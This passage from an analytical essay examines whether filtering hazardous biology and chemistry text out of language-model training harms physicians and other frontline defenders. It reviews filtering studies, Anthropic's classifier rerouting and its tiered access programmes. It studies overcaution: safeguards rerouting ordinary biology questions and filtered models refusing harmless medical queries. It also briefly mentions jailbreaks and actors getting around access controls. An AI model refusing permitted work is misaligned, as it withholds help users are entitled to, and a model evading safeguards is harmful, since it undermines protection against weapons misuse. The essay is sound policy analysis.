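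EleutherAI also printed twelve randomly chosen documents that the strict classifier had removed, none of which explains how to make or spread a weapon. One is about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, another is about oil prices, and a third is about protecting computer programs from copying. Others are medical, including a paper on whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics.

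Twelve documents are too few to estimate how much medicine the filter removed. EleutherAI acknowledges its filters probably discard a lot of harmless text, and says it chose to remove too much rather than too little. It expects better filters to be more precise. The examples still support premise 4 to the extent that a real filter removed text about patients. They don't show that the model lacks any useful knowledge, since its training data may have included thousands of other documents about hepatitis B.

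### What the exam questions measure

The raw scores are hard to interpret because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right. A better measure is how much of the model's advantage over guessing disappears:

share lost = (unfiltered score − filtered score) ÷ (unfiltered score − 25%)

With the strict classifier in the last stage, the model lost half its advantage when it could see the four options and 84% when it could not. The lenient filter discarded far fewer documents but still removed 61% of the advantage when the options were hidden. Hiding the options makes it harder to score well without knowing the subject. On the original test, someone who always picked the longest answer would have scored 46%, and three language models answered almost a third of the questions correctly from the options alone. EleutherAI removed those questions from the version with options.

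The hazard test also covers knowledge that defenders could use. One question is why microbiologists and historians find it hard to tell a natural epidemic from a deliberate attack, which a local health officer might well want to know. Part of the fall in the hazard score may therefore reflect lost knowledge that defenders could use.

The general exam, MMLU, covers 57 subjects at school, university and professional level. EleutherAI reported high-school and college biology separately and found little change. It left virology and medical genetics out of that biology score because they overlap so much with the hazard test. Anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine remained in an average of 53 subjects, alongside law and history. If a filter had lowered the scores in those four medical subjects by 10 points each and changed nothing else, the average of the 53 would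 have fallen by only

10 × 4 ÷ 53 ≈ 0.75 points

if every subject counted equally. The keyword-only filter lowered the score on the whole exam by 1.7 points. A serious loss of medical knowledge could therefore have gone unnoticed, though nothing in the results suggests that one occurred.

Even a separate medical score would be a poor measure of how well a model handles frontline tasks. Exam questions usually include the relevant facts and have one answer, whereas a physician has to decide which facts are relevant, suspect a disease they have never seen and know whom to phone. General biology overlaps even less with this work, since a model can explain how cells divide without knowing that a painless black sore may be anthrax.

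### Anthropic's narrower result

Anthropic's experiment covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, so it is closer to the case of the physician with five nerve-agent patients. Chen and colleagues report that filtering lowered the model's accuracy on hazard questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. By the formula above, the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. It showed no significant loss on the team's tests of ordinary chemistry and biology, mathematics, code, prose or general knowledge.

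That is less than the loss in most of EleutherAI's models, but the two teams used different models and questions, and Anthropic didn't publish how much text it removed. Anthropic's team could have removed more by lowering the threshold, but it found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. Medicine depends on both, and the team doesn't seem to have published a separate medical score.

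One of Anthropic's failures suggests that it is hard to specify what a filter should keep. The team tested several classifiers on artificial documents, and the best was a large language model that followed a written description of harmful content. But when the team added this classifier as a second check on real training data, the trained model did slightly better on the hazard questions than a model trained without filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones, and that harm is too subtle to specify in a simple prompt. A classifier may not reliably follow an instruction such as "remove production methods but keep treatment" across millions of web pages.

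### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing a whole document for one hazardous passage wastes the rest of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for hazard knowledge, while preserving biology.

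A classifier marked medical tokens according to their context, because a word like "virus" can refer to an infection or a computer program. One version kept the marked tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them, and another replaced them with a blank placeholder. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did.

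The largest models filtered for medical content scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering also made them slightly worse at biology, but not at other sciences or the humanities. This suggests that the unintended losses from filtering are mostly in subjects close to its target. Biology is fairly distant from medicine, whereas treating anthrax and producing it involve the same bacterium. Token filtering that targets anthrax weapons could therefore reduce knowledge of anthrax care more than filtering medicine reduced knowledge of biology.

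Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. An unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with blanks, and about one-thirtieth to match the largest model trained with document filtering. If a filter removes protective text, the gap between what filtered and unfiltered models can tell a physician may widen as models grow.

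That trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford point out that a much larger model might learn a lot from the few passages a filter misses, and their largest model was tiny by current standards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and whether removing one subject can seriously damage a model's abilities in another.

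Rathi and Radford also asked their filtered models common health questions from the public, which seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a filtered model on the kind of question a defender would ask. Another AI model rated the token-filtered models' answers far less correct than the unfiltered model's. Some were nonsense, and others were fluent but false, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A physician would reject that claim but might accept an equally fluent mistake about plague. No developer proposes to remove all of medicine, so the experiment doesn't show how often a hazard filter would cause such mistakes.

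A developer could train a filtered model to refuse questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. After refusal training, the models trained with blanks declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A refusal would be better for a physician than a false answer, because the physician would know to phone someone. But filtered models were poor at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease, so they might refuse far more than questions about the hazard.

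### Anthrax in the training data

Anthrax shows how far a physician's needs overlap with an attacker's. The physician first needs to ask about exposure, such as whether the patient handles animal hides or opened a suspicious letter, and whether anyone else is ill. The physician also needs to know the signs. On the skin, anthrax causes a painless sore that turns black. Inhaled anthrax begins like influenza and can quickly lead to severe breathlessness, and an X-ray often shows a widening of the middle of the chest.

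He should take blood samples for culture, preferably before giving antibiotics, and warn the laboratory that he suspects anthrax. Treatment has to start before the results arrive, and severe cases may need an antitoxin as well as several antibiotics. People who inhaled spores but feel well need antibiotics for about two months, because spores can stay dormant in the lungs. He also has to phone the health department without waiting for confirmation. Most of the physicians in Cosgrove's test mismanaged anthrax, so a model could help with much of this.

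A filter against anthrax weapons would target information on obtaining a dangerous strain, growing it in quantity, turning it into a form that people can inhale and spreading it. Almost none of that information would help the physician. Premise 4 is true for him only if filters discard useful text along with the dangerous text.

Filters may remove text that frontline defenders need because it uses the same words as hazardous text. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a paper on dual-use knowledge, argues that keyword rules cannot separate hazardous from harmless knowledge because the two share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect. For example, a treatment guideline and a paper on spore production both mention the same bacterium, its spores and inhalation.

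The table applies EleutherAI's two thresholds to four imaginary documents with invented scores. The strict classifier removed a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105, so it discarded even text with an estimated chance of about 99% of being harmless. The lenient classifier used a threshold of 0.5.

| Document | Highest score of any chunk | Keywords only | Strict classifier | Lenient classifier |
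|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient leaflet with one listed term | Not scored | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Treatment guideline | 0.005 | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Medical review with a section on past weapons programmes | 0.2 | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Paper on producing spores | 0.9 | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The medical review is the hard case because it may have ten pages on symptoms and treatment and one on how governments once made anthrax weapons. Both of EleutherAI's stricter filters would remove the whole review. A token filter could in principle remove only the page on weapons, but Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and separating weapons content from medical content about the same disease would be harder than separating medicine from everything else.

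Long documents are at particular risk because a single chunk can condemn them. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 3% of harmless chunks, independently of each other. A one-chunk leaflet then has a 3% chance of removal, while a ten-chunk handbook has a chance of

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

The handbook is also more likely to mention production or weapons somewhere. A strict filter would therefore tend to remove the most thorough clinical texts and leave leaflets, news stories and short encyclopedia entries.

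That may be enough for the physician. Stating the link between a black sore and anthrax takes one sentence, and many sources repeat it, whereas a production method is long and appears in few places. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from scraps left in mostly English web pages. Similarly, a filtered model might learn the main signs of anthrax from passing mentions and still not know how to prepare spores. EleutherAI suspects that filtering works on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a few documents. If so, a filter would hurt the attacker more than the physician even if it discarded plenty of clinical text, which counts against premise 4. But nobody seems to have tested this on clinical questions.

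Nerve agents may be an easier case, because some common pesticides poison people in the same way and hospitals treat both with similar antidotes. A model could therefore learn most of what the physician needs from text about farm accidents. A filter would remove that text only if it treated pesticide poisoning as a weapons subject.

The crew that cleans a contaminated building probably has more to lose than the physician. They need to know how long spores survive, how air carries them between rooms and what destroys them. An attacker would want to know much of that too, so even a very precise filter might be designed to remove it. If premise 4 applies to any frontline defenders, it probably applies most to those who handle the agent rather than the patient.

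### Whether a filter can be precise

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, has publicly explained why the company decided against filtering as its approach to chemical and biological weapons. He said removing only very specific information had fairly small effects on what models could do in these areas, and broader filtering had mixed results. He thought more research might have helped, but that making a model truly unhelpful to an attacker would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that it would be far less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models look up information themselves.

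Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Wei's account was useful but left out important details: how sophisticated Anthropic's filters were, whether the company replaced the discarded text, and which tests it used. He said that in his own project, replacing flagged documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He agreed that crude filters would struggle to be precise and that multiple-choice tests have many limitations. He also suggested training a second version of the model for registered scientists.

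O'Brien and Wei could both be right, because O'Brien was describing models with about 7 billion parameters and no tools, while Wei was worried about much more capable models that can search the web. Chen and colleagues' result fits Wei's account of narrow filters, since their model kept two-thirds of its advantage on hazard questions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also partly supports Wei, concluding from existing studies that filtering whole scientific domains can produce durable safeguards, while filtering niche topics does not. But Anthropic does not seem to have published the broader experiments that Wei mentioned, so outsiders can't check how much science those filters removed.

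If Wei is right, a narrow filter would remove little that the physician needs but would hardly hinder an attacker, while a broad one would hinder the attacker by removing text that the physician might also need. Premise 4 would then be true only of filters broad enough to hinder an attacker.

If O'Brien is right, developers have more options. But replacing text preserves only the kind of knowledge the new text contains. Extra papers on ordinary cell biology would protect a model's biology score but teach it nothing about anthrax. In EleutherAI's experiment, the keyword screen had flagged the replacement documents and the classifier had then cleared them, so some may have been clinical. The team chose them to maintain the share of scientific text, not to preserve what frontline defenders need.

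A developer could choose replacements for that purpose by asking physicians and fire crews to write, or at least check, pages on recognising and treating each disease. The pages would leave out production details, and the developer would add them to the training data after filtering. Language models could produce many versions of each page. EleutherAI used them in a similar way to train its classifier, having them rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. Nobody seems to have tried this for protective knowledge. If it worked, the loss in premise 4 would come from a developer's failure to add the pages, not from filtering itself.

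Another option is to keep the hazardous text and label it. *Mark, Don't Erase* describes a method that marks hazardous passages during training so that the finished model refuses questions about them. It reports that these refusals spread to related harmless material much less than those from ordinary refusal training. However, the hazardous knowledge remains in the model, so a jailbreak might bring it out. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection to an older method of labelling training text.

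Some researchers are instead trying to make the gap harder to fill. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also targeted medicine, filtered out medical text and repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting such text while it learned everything else. To reach the unfiltered model's level, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much training on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone. That would slow an attacker who had downloaded the model, but presumably also a hospital wanting to train it on its own guidelines.

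### Supplying the missing document

Filtered models can use a document that someone gives them, which limits the loss. EleutherAI's evidence comes from 1,000 questions that another AI model wrote from summaries of hazard-related papers. The filtered models answered almost at random until they had the summary in the prompt. As EleutherAI notes, supplying the summary is like a search that always finds the right page, with no misleading or conflicting information. The question-writing instructions also excluded biodefence, so the test is only indirect evidence about protective knowledge.

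A physician who already suspects anthrax can easily find the health department's guidance and read it or paste it into the prompt. A model with web search could also find it for him. So a filter may delay him by only a few minutes when he needs guidance on treatment and reporting.

Filtering could hurt a physician far more before he suspects anthrax than after. If he thinks the patient has influenza, he won't think to give the model a page on anthrax. Web search may not help if the filtered model no longer connects the symptoms with the disease, because it may search for pneumonia and find plenty of good advice about pneumonia. A search for the symptoms themselves might still turn up anthrax, especially if the physician mentions the X-ray or the patient's job.

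This weakens the whole argument, because premises 3 and 4 are strongest at different points in the same emergency. AI probably helps unskilled people most with treatment and clean-up, but a physician can often replace the information that the filter removed about those tasks. The physician can't easily do so when trying to recognise the disease, but the evidence that AI helps the unskilled most is weakest for that task. Background tools such as AI Consult are an exception, because filtering out the signs of anthrax could make such a tool miss a case that the physician hadn't suspected either.

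### The experiment that would test the premise

Nobody seems to have published a test of how a model with hazard filtering performs on frontline tasks. EleutherAI released its models, but physicians could not use them as they are. According to the documentation page for the unfiltered version, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the models often repeat themselves, don't follow instructions and work best on structured tests.

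A proper experiment would start with four versions of a more capable model that differ only in their training data. One would be trained on unfiltered data, one on narrowly filtered data, one on broadly filtered data, and one on broadly filtered data with protective pages added afterwards. The researchers would then give all four the same instruction-following training.

Researchers could first test the models alone, without recruiting physicians, on cases like Armitage's, which included anthrax, plague and smallpox, with ordinary illnesses mixed in. They would also ask the models about antidotes, protective clothing, decontamination and reporting. If the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on these questions and much worse on hazard questions, that would be strong evidence against premise 4.

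The second stage would randomly assign general physicians, fire crews and specialists to one of the models without telling them which. Participants would get no hint that a case involved a weapon. Some would have web search and some would not, to show how much of the loss a search can repair. The researchers would record whether people recognised the hazard, how long they took to call for help and whether they did anything dangerous. For each group,

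loss from filtering = result with the unfiltered model − result with the filtered model

The objection predicts a larger loss among physicians and fire crews than among specialists facing the same cases.

Such a trial would need about 290 physicians in each group, with one case each, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in anthrax recognition from 80% with the unfiltered model to 70% with the filtered one. Comparing the losses of physicians and specialists would take more participants. Training the models would add to the cost, although EleutherAI did all its pretraining runs under a computing contract worth $476,000. Larger models would cost more, but a developer that already trains them could afford the first stage and could run it before deciding how strict to make its filter.

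## Who gets restricted capabilities back

If a filter takes useful knowledge away from some people, the developer can offer them a fuller model. This answers the objection only if frontline defenders can get it before they need it. No developer seems to have tried this with a filtered chatbot. The nearest case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with a classifier safeguard instead of filtering. At first, the safeguard sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model. Over the next five months, Anthropic restored access to different groups at different times.

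### One model for the public, another for registered users

O'Brien suggested that a developer train one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. The general version, which more than 99% of users would have, would get only the usual final training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Before that final training, the dual-use version would also be trained on the text that the filter removed and any other sensitive dual-use text. Only people who had registered in advance, such as biologists, could use it. O'Brien guessed that the general version might be useful up to about the first year of a PhD.

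The dual-use version could cost much less than the original model. EleutherAI's keyword screen removed about 8% of the web documents, so training once on the removed text would take roughly 8% as much computation as the original training, if those documents were of ordinary length. Maiwald and colleagues found that this kind of retraining restored nearly all the lost performance in protein models. But the developer would have to repeat the final training and safety tests on the dual-use version of every new model.

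The proposal depends on a guess about who needs the knowledge. O'Brien suggested that dual-use knowledge might benefit a fairly small set of scientists, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. According to the objection, the main losers are instead physicians, fire crews and students, nearly all of whom would be ordinary users under this scheme. Registration makes up for most of the loss if O'Brien is right. But if the objection is right, the developer gives the knowledge back to virologists, who could have looked up much of it anyway, and leaves everyone else with the filtered version.

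In principle, a developer could register physicians too. If it had 500 million users, 1% would be five million accounts, enough for all the virologists and many doctors, whose licences are fairly easy to check. But a physician who never expects to see nerve-agent poisoning has no reason to register beforehand, and he can't do it while five patients are struggling to breathe. His hospital could register all its staff, but then his access would depend on where he works.

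A large registered group also carries more risk. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that someone steals a given account or uses it for harm. With 5,000 accounts, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 0.5%. With five million accounts it is

1 − 0.999999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might keep the group small and prefer people whose employers can vouch for them. Even scientists are not always safe users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development.

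### Hazard knowledge in removable parameters

A method called *gradient routing* might produce both versions in one training run. Rathi and Radford describe it as an attempt to separate a model's capabilities from one another during training. Normally, any passage of text can change any of the model's parameters. With gradient routing, the developer reserves some parameters for the hazardous subject and makes hazardous passages update only those. The developer can then delete the reserved parameters from the public version and keep them in the version for registered users.

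Gradient routing may also cope better than a filter with labelling mistakes. When a filter misses a hazardous passage, the model learns from it. The parameters reserved by gradient routing may absorb what the model learns from a passage nobody labelled, because they already deal with the subject. Rathi and Radford say this should work in principle.

Physicians could lose useful knowledge, though, if the model learned how to treat anthrax in the same parameters as how to produce it, because deleting those parameters would remove both. Even with a cheaper way to make the version that keeps this knowledge, someone still has to decide who may use it.

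### Claude Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Fable 5 came out alongside Mythos 5, which used the same model with some safeguards relaxed. According to HLTH (2026), only selected biology researchers and participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that secure critical software, could use Mythos 5 in June. Everyone else had Fable 5, and most biology questions went to one of Anthropic's older Opus models. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that this drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers. At that stage, Anthropic said only that it would consider ways to open access for biology research and would later announce who was eligible.

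Anthropic later said it had made the safeguard so broad on purpose, because developing a more precise one first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never asked about biology.

On August 7 the company introduced a narrower classifier. It had rewritten the rules for what to block, describing harmless uses in detail, then asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, the new classifier rerouted about 85% fewer biology-related requests. Fable 5 could now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology coursework, and give clinicians more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

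An 85% fall in reroutings could have happened without any improvement for specialists. If 90 of every 100 reroutings had come from everyday questions and ten from virologists, Anthropic could have reached that figure by removing 85 of the 90. A month later, *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% more narrowly, as a fall in how often the safeguards reacted to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. By that description, the figure does not cover specialists' requests.

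On August 27, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year, but a virologist with one of these subscriptions still got answers about virology from an Opus model.

The Life Sciences Verification Program was meant to change that. By the time Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and expected to open enrolment to other scientists soon. Participants can use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while its other safeguards stay in place. The programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models. By November, life-science researchers could apply, and those who passed the checks could use the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

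### Physicians before virologists

A few chosen biologists had the fuller model from the start. Physicians and students got most of their access back in August, but most virologists and toxicologists had to wait until at least the autumn. This order counts against the objection that safeguards hurt the unskilled most. If it were right, we would expect physicians and students to have waited longest.

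One likely reason is that everyday medical questions are easier than research questions to distinguish from an attacker's. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A vaccine researcher's request can therefore look much like an attacker's, whereas a question about a patient's rash rarely does.

This counts against premise 4, that a safeguard can't separate protective knowledge from hazard knowledge. But the separation is easier for a classifier than for a filter. A classifier assesses a single request, which is usually specific and may mention a patient, while a filter has to assess documents, some of which cover both symptoms and production. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to restore answers to everyday questions first, since far more of its customers presumably ask them. So the order doesn't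 prove that those answers were the easiest to restore.

This favourable account is weakest on toxicology. When the physician in the small-town emergency department asks what is wrong with his five patients, he is asking a clinical question, which Anthropic wants Fable to answer. But his question also involves toxicology, and in August toxicology questions went to Opus 5. Anthropic deliberately kept a safety margin, so the classifier reroutes some requests that are very likely harmless, and his could be one of them.

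Even then he would get an answer, and probably a good one. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 5, got all of Armitage's cases right. A stronger model might do better with a confused description typed in a hurry, but for standard treatment the difference is probably small. The physician therefore loses only the difference between two capable models when his question is rerouted. He could lose more with a filtered model, because no other model can answer him unless the developer keeps one running that has the missing knowledge.

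Specialists may not lose much on average either. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap, which is smaller than the margin of error it gave for earlier models on the same test, to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. But a small average loss across many kinds of science can include a large loss in one of them. Anthropic does not give Fable 5.2's score on the protein-design test, where a virologist or a drug developer would be more likely to notice a difference.

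### Who can pass verification

In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as a model for vetted individuals and organisations, but only a set of US organisations had it at the time. In November, the company wrote about giving "vetted organizations" access to Mythos 5.2 and invited life-science researchers to apply. Neither announcement includes clinicians among those who can apply. A general physician isn't a life-science researcher in the usual sense, and a volunteer fire crew isn't one at all. Anthropic may think clinicians don't need the programme because Fable already answers clinical questions, which would be reasonable if not for toxicology.

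Small hospitals can afford the price, but the conditions of use are harder for them. At Anthropic's starting rates of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a 5,000-token case description and a 2,000-token answer would cost about 12 cents. By default, the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety, and a hospital may not want to send patients' details on those terms. Anthropic is developing a system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure, but large organisations are better placed to run one. The restriction to American organisations would also have excluded a clinic like Penda's in Nairobi in September, however careful its staff were.

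What students get back depends on how specialised their work is and whether they belong to a laboratory. A coursework question about how botulinum toxin works touches on toxicology, but it is the sort of educational question that Anthropic tried to let its models answer again in August. A doctoral student in a virology laboratory can perhaps use her institution's access. Someone who wants to enter the field but has no laboratory yet can't, and under O'Brien's scheme the general version would start to fall short at about the point where they began to specialise.

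In cybersecurity, Anthropic served selected defenders first. It gave Project Glasswing's participants an earlier Mythos model, extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and then gave participants Mythos 5 in June. Its generally available models blocked most cybersecurity work during this period. On October 6, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offered security teams three levels of access, all including Mythos 5.1. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced free scans for open-source software projects, along with models and on-site engineers for the people who protect power grids and water systems. It said these defenders had decades of experience but severe shortages of resources, which makes them more like a specialist in a poorly funded laboratory than a physician who has never seen anthrax. Their help came about six months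 after the first selected organisations got access. If a developer released a dual-use biology model in the same order, national laboratories would probably get it long before county hospitals.

The October programmes also suggest a way to help people who would never pass verification themselves. A developer could give the fuller model to poison-control centres and state health agencies, whose staff would use it when a physician calls. The physician would need no account, and a toxicologist would check the model's answer before passing it on. NACCHO found that most local health departments already have strong partnerships with state agencies, so many of the necessary connections exist. But like web search, this arrangement would make up for losses in treatment and clean-up much better than for losses in recognition.

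### How quickly a developer can correct a mistake

Anthropic made its first large correction about two months after releasing Fable 5, having spent several weeks rewriting and retraining the classifier. It did not have to retrain Fable itself, and Wei gave this adaptability as one reason Anthropic preferred classifiers to filtering. A developer whose filter had removed too much clinical text would have to train the model further on the missing material, then repeat the final training and the tests. Adding a few thousand pages on treatment might be quick, but a company might well wait for its next model instead.

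Mistakes are also easier to find with a classifier, because users can see when it reroutes a request to another model and can report errors. Anthropic uses these reports to narrow its safeguards. Gaps in a filtered model's answers are harder to notice, so users would report few of them, and the developer would have to find most by testing.

The same flexibility makes access less reliable. A developer can tighten a classifier or close an access programme at short notice, and governments can also restrict access. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the US government lifted export controls on it. A poison-control centre that relied on such a model would need a plan for working without it.

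A provider could also combine the two safeguards in a kind of reversed Fable. The public would use a filtered model, and a classifier would send clinical questions about hazards to a fuller one. The physician would get the fuller model's help without registering or even knowing that he needed that model. An attacker could pretend to be a physician, but he would have to extract production methods while appearing to ask about symptoms and treatment. Some attackers might manage that with a jailbreak, so the provider would give up part of the protection that filtering offers.

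This works only while the provider runs both models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove a classifier that comes with it, and a developer that released the fuller version to registered users could not stop them from copying it. The developer could publish the filtered version and keep the fuller one on its own servers. But a clinic that uses the downloaded model because it has no reliable internet can't depend on those servers, so the protective knowledge it needs has to be in the version that everyone can download.

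## Weighing defenders' losses against attacks prevented

According to Premise 5, the loss from hazard filtering falls on people as skilled as the attacker whom developers fear. Even if it does, the filter may prevent enough harm to be worth the loss. Judging this takes two calculations. The first compares frontline defenders' losses with specialists', and the second compares all the defenders' losses with the attacks a filter prevents. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so both worked examples use invented numbers.

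### Frontline defenders and specialists

For each group of defenders,

loss = cases × (success with the full model − success with the filtered model) × stakes

A case is an occasion when someone consults the model about a hazard, and the stakes are a weight for the harm that one failure does. Suppose frontline defenders have 1,000 cases a year and handle 75% of them correctly with the full model but 65% with the filtered one. Specialists have 200 cases and handle 93% correctly with the full model and 91% with the filtered one. If every failure has a weight of 1, frontline defenders lose

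1,000 × (0.75 − 0.65) × 1 = 100

and specialists lose

200 × (0.93 − 0.91) × 1 = 4

These numbers fit premise 5, but the ten-point drop depends on the filter removing a lot of clinical text. If the filter keeps that text and frontline defenders' success rate falls only to 74%, they lose 10.

Specialists also develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. Suppose they have 50 such projects, filtering makes 10 of them fail, and each failed project does as much harm as 20 mishandled cases. The specialists' loss is then 4 + 10 × 20 = 204, and they lose the most whichever filter the developer uses.

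| Assumptions | Frontline loss | Specialist loss |
|---|---|---|
| Broad filter, cases only | 100 | 4 |
| Filter spares clinical text, cases only | 10 | 4 |
| Broad filter, 10 projects fail | 100 | 204 |
| Filter spares clinical text, 10 projects fail | 10 | 204 |

Five failed projects would be enough to reverse the ranking with the broad filter, and one would be enough with the filter that spares clinical text. Ten failures is probably too high an estimate for a text filter, because specialists can usually replace the missing text, so a delay is more likely than a failure. Ten is more plausible for protein models, which filtering made much worse at viral proteins.

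Premise 5 is therefore true only if the filter removes text that frontline defenders use and does little damage to the development of countermeasures.

### Equal skill and unequal tasks

A developer can reply that physicians and attackers have different tasks even if they are equally skilled, since a physician has to recognise anthrax and an attacker has to produce it. This reply weakens premise 5 more for physicians than for crews that clean contaminated buildings, because the crews' questions about spores overlap with an attacker's.

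Another reply is that a safeguard against novices has to burden novices, since a filter that only virologists noticed would not be working. That is correct for hazard knowledge, but it doesn't justify removing protective knowledge. A hospital can lock up its poisons to keep untrained staff away from them without locking up the antidotes too.

### The break-even point

To compare the defenders' losses with attacks, both have to be in the same unit. Suppose one mishandled frontline case in 20 costs a life. The 100 failures under the broad filter then cost 5 lives a year, nearly all of them in ordinary cases such as pesticide poisonings, because attacks are so rare. Suppose also that a successful attack by a novice would kill 10,000 people. The filter breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of such an attack by

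5 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 2,000

The first filter would break even if it lowered the chance of an attack from 0.15% a year to 0.10%, for example. With the filter that spares clinical text, the loss is half a life a year, so lowering the chance by 0.005 percentage points is enough. This second filter is better for defenders, but it may also hinder attackers less, so it could still fail to break even.

How much the broad filter must lower the yearly chance of an attack depends heavily on the attack's size. If a novice could kill only 100 people, the filter would have to lower that chance by 5 percentage points, which is hardly possible unless such attacks are already common. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, cites a count of biological terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019. The attacks, most of which involved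 anthrax, salmonella or ricin, killed nine people in total. An aircraft spraying 100 kilograms of anthrax over Washington might kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, but the anthrax letters of 2001 contained about five grams. Righetti thinks an attack on that larger scale is plausible only for groups with at least moderate resources.

Past attacks suggest that filtering is easier to justify for text on building contagious viruses than for text on anthrax or chemical poisons, though they are an imperfect guide to what novices could do with AI. This distinction also suits physicians, who may need the model to recognise anthrax or a nerve agent but never need to know how to assemble a virus. A developer could therefore filter text on building viruses strictly, and text on anthrax and chemical poisons leniently or not at all.

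### Attackers whom a filter does not stop

A filter aimed at novices does little about attackers who already have the knowledge. When they attack, frontline defenders face the consequences with a weaker model. The full break-even condition is

*d* × *D* > *L* + *s* × *h*

where

- *d* is the cut in the yearly chance of a novice attack,
- *D* is the number of deaths in such an attack,
- *L* is the number of lives that filtering costs each year in ordinary cases,
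- *s* is the yearly chance of an attack by skilled actors,
- *h* is the number of extra deaths in that attack because defenders recognise it more slowly.

If *s* is 1% and *h* is 100, filtering causes one more death a year. The total rises from 5 to 6, and the required cut rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,700. This change is small, but *h* could be much larger for a contagious disease, which spreads every day that the first case goes unrecognised. If *h* were 5,000, filtering would cause 50 more deaths a year from skilled attacks, which is more than from all the ordinary cases. Novice attacks that happen despite the filter would add similar losses.

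Policy analysts also distinguish attackers by skill. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a RAND report that sorts possible attackers into six types. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training, but it mostly won't stop a state or a well-funded group, which governments have to deter instead. The RAND report covers only events at least about ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, so it offers little evidence about smaller attacks.

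Reported misuse cases suggest that some people seeking dangerous help are experienced. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of the five possible biological weapons cases that Anthropic disrupted involved research on making dangerous viruses more harmful or transmissible. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern were linked to substantial dual-use research and routinely got around its access controls. An outside reviewer said nobody knew whether anyone meant to weaponise the research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

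These cases can't show how common skilled attackers are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its examples as the most notable and novel the company found, not as typical, so it probably leaves out frightening but incompetent requests. Bettelheim and Owens also mention a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought AI's chief threat was lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. That supports the developers' focus on novices, though it is an opinion about the future.

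The risk from each group can be roughly estimated from Righetti's figures. For each of three groups, he multiplies the number of people by their chances of being able to make a virus, carrying out the plan and wanting to try in a given year. With his central values, the 150,000 or so people with PhDs in laboratory biology account for about three-quarters of the risk without advanced AI. In his main AI scenario, their share falls to about a fifth, and people with only a bachelor's degree in science or technology account for about 60%. If he is right, a filter aimed at novices would prevent little if AI gave attackers no help, but could prevent most of the risk that AI adds. He also assumes that AI doubles the share of PhD holders who could make a virus, so filtering might hinder some skilled attackers too.

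### What published risk estimates add

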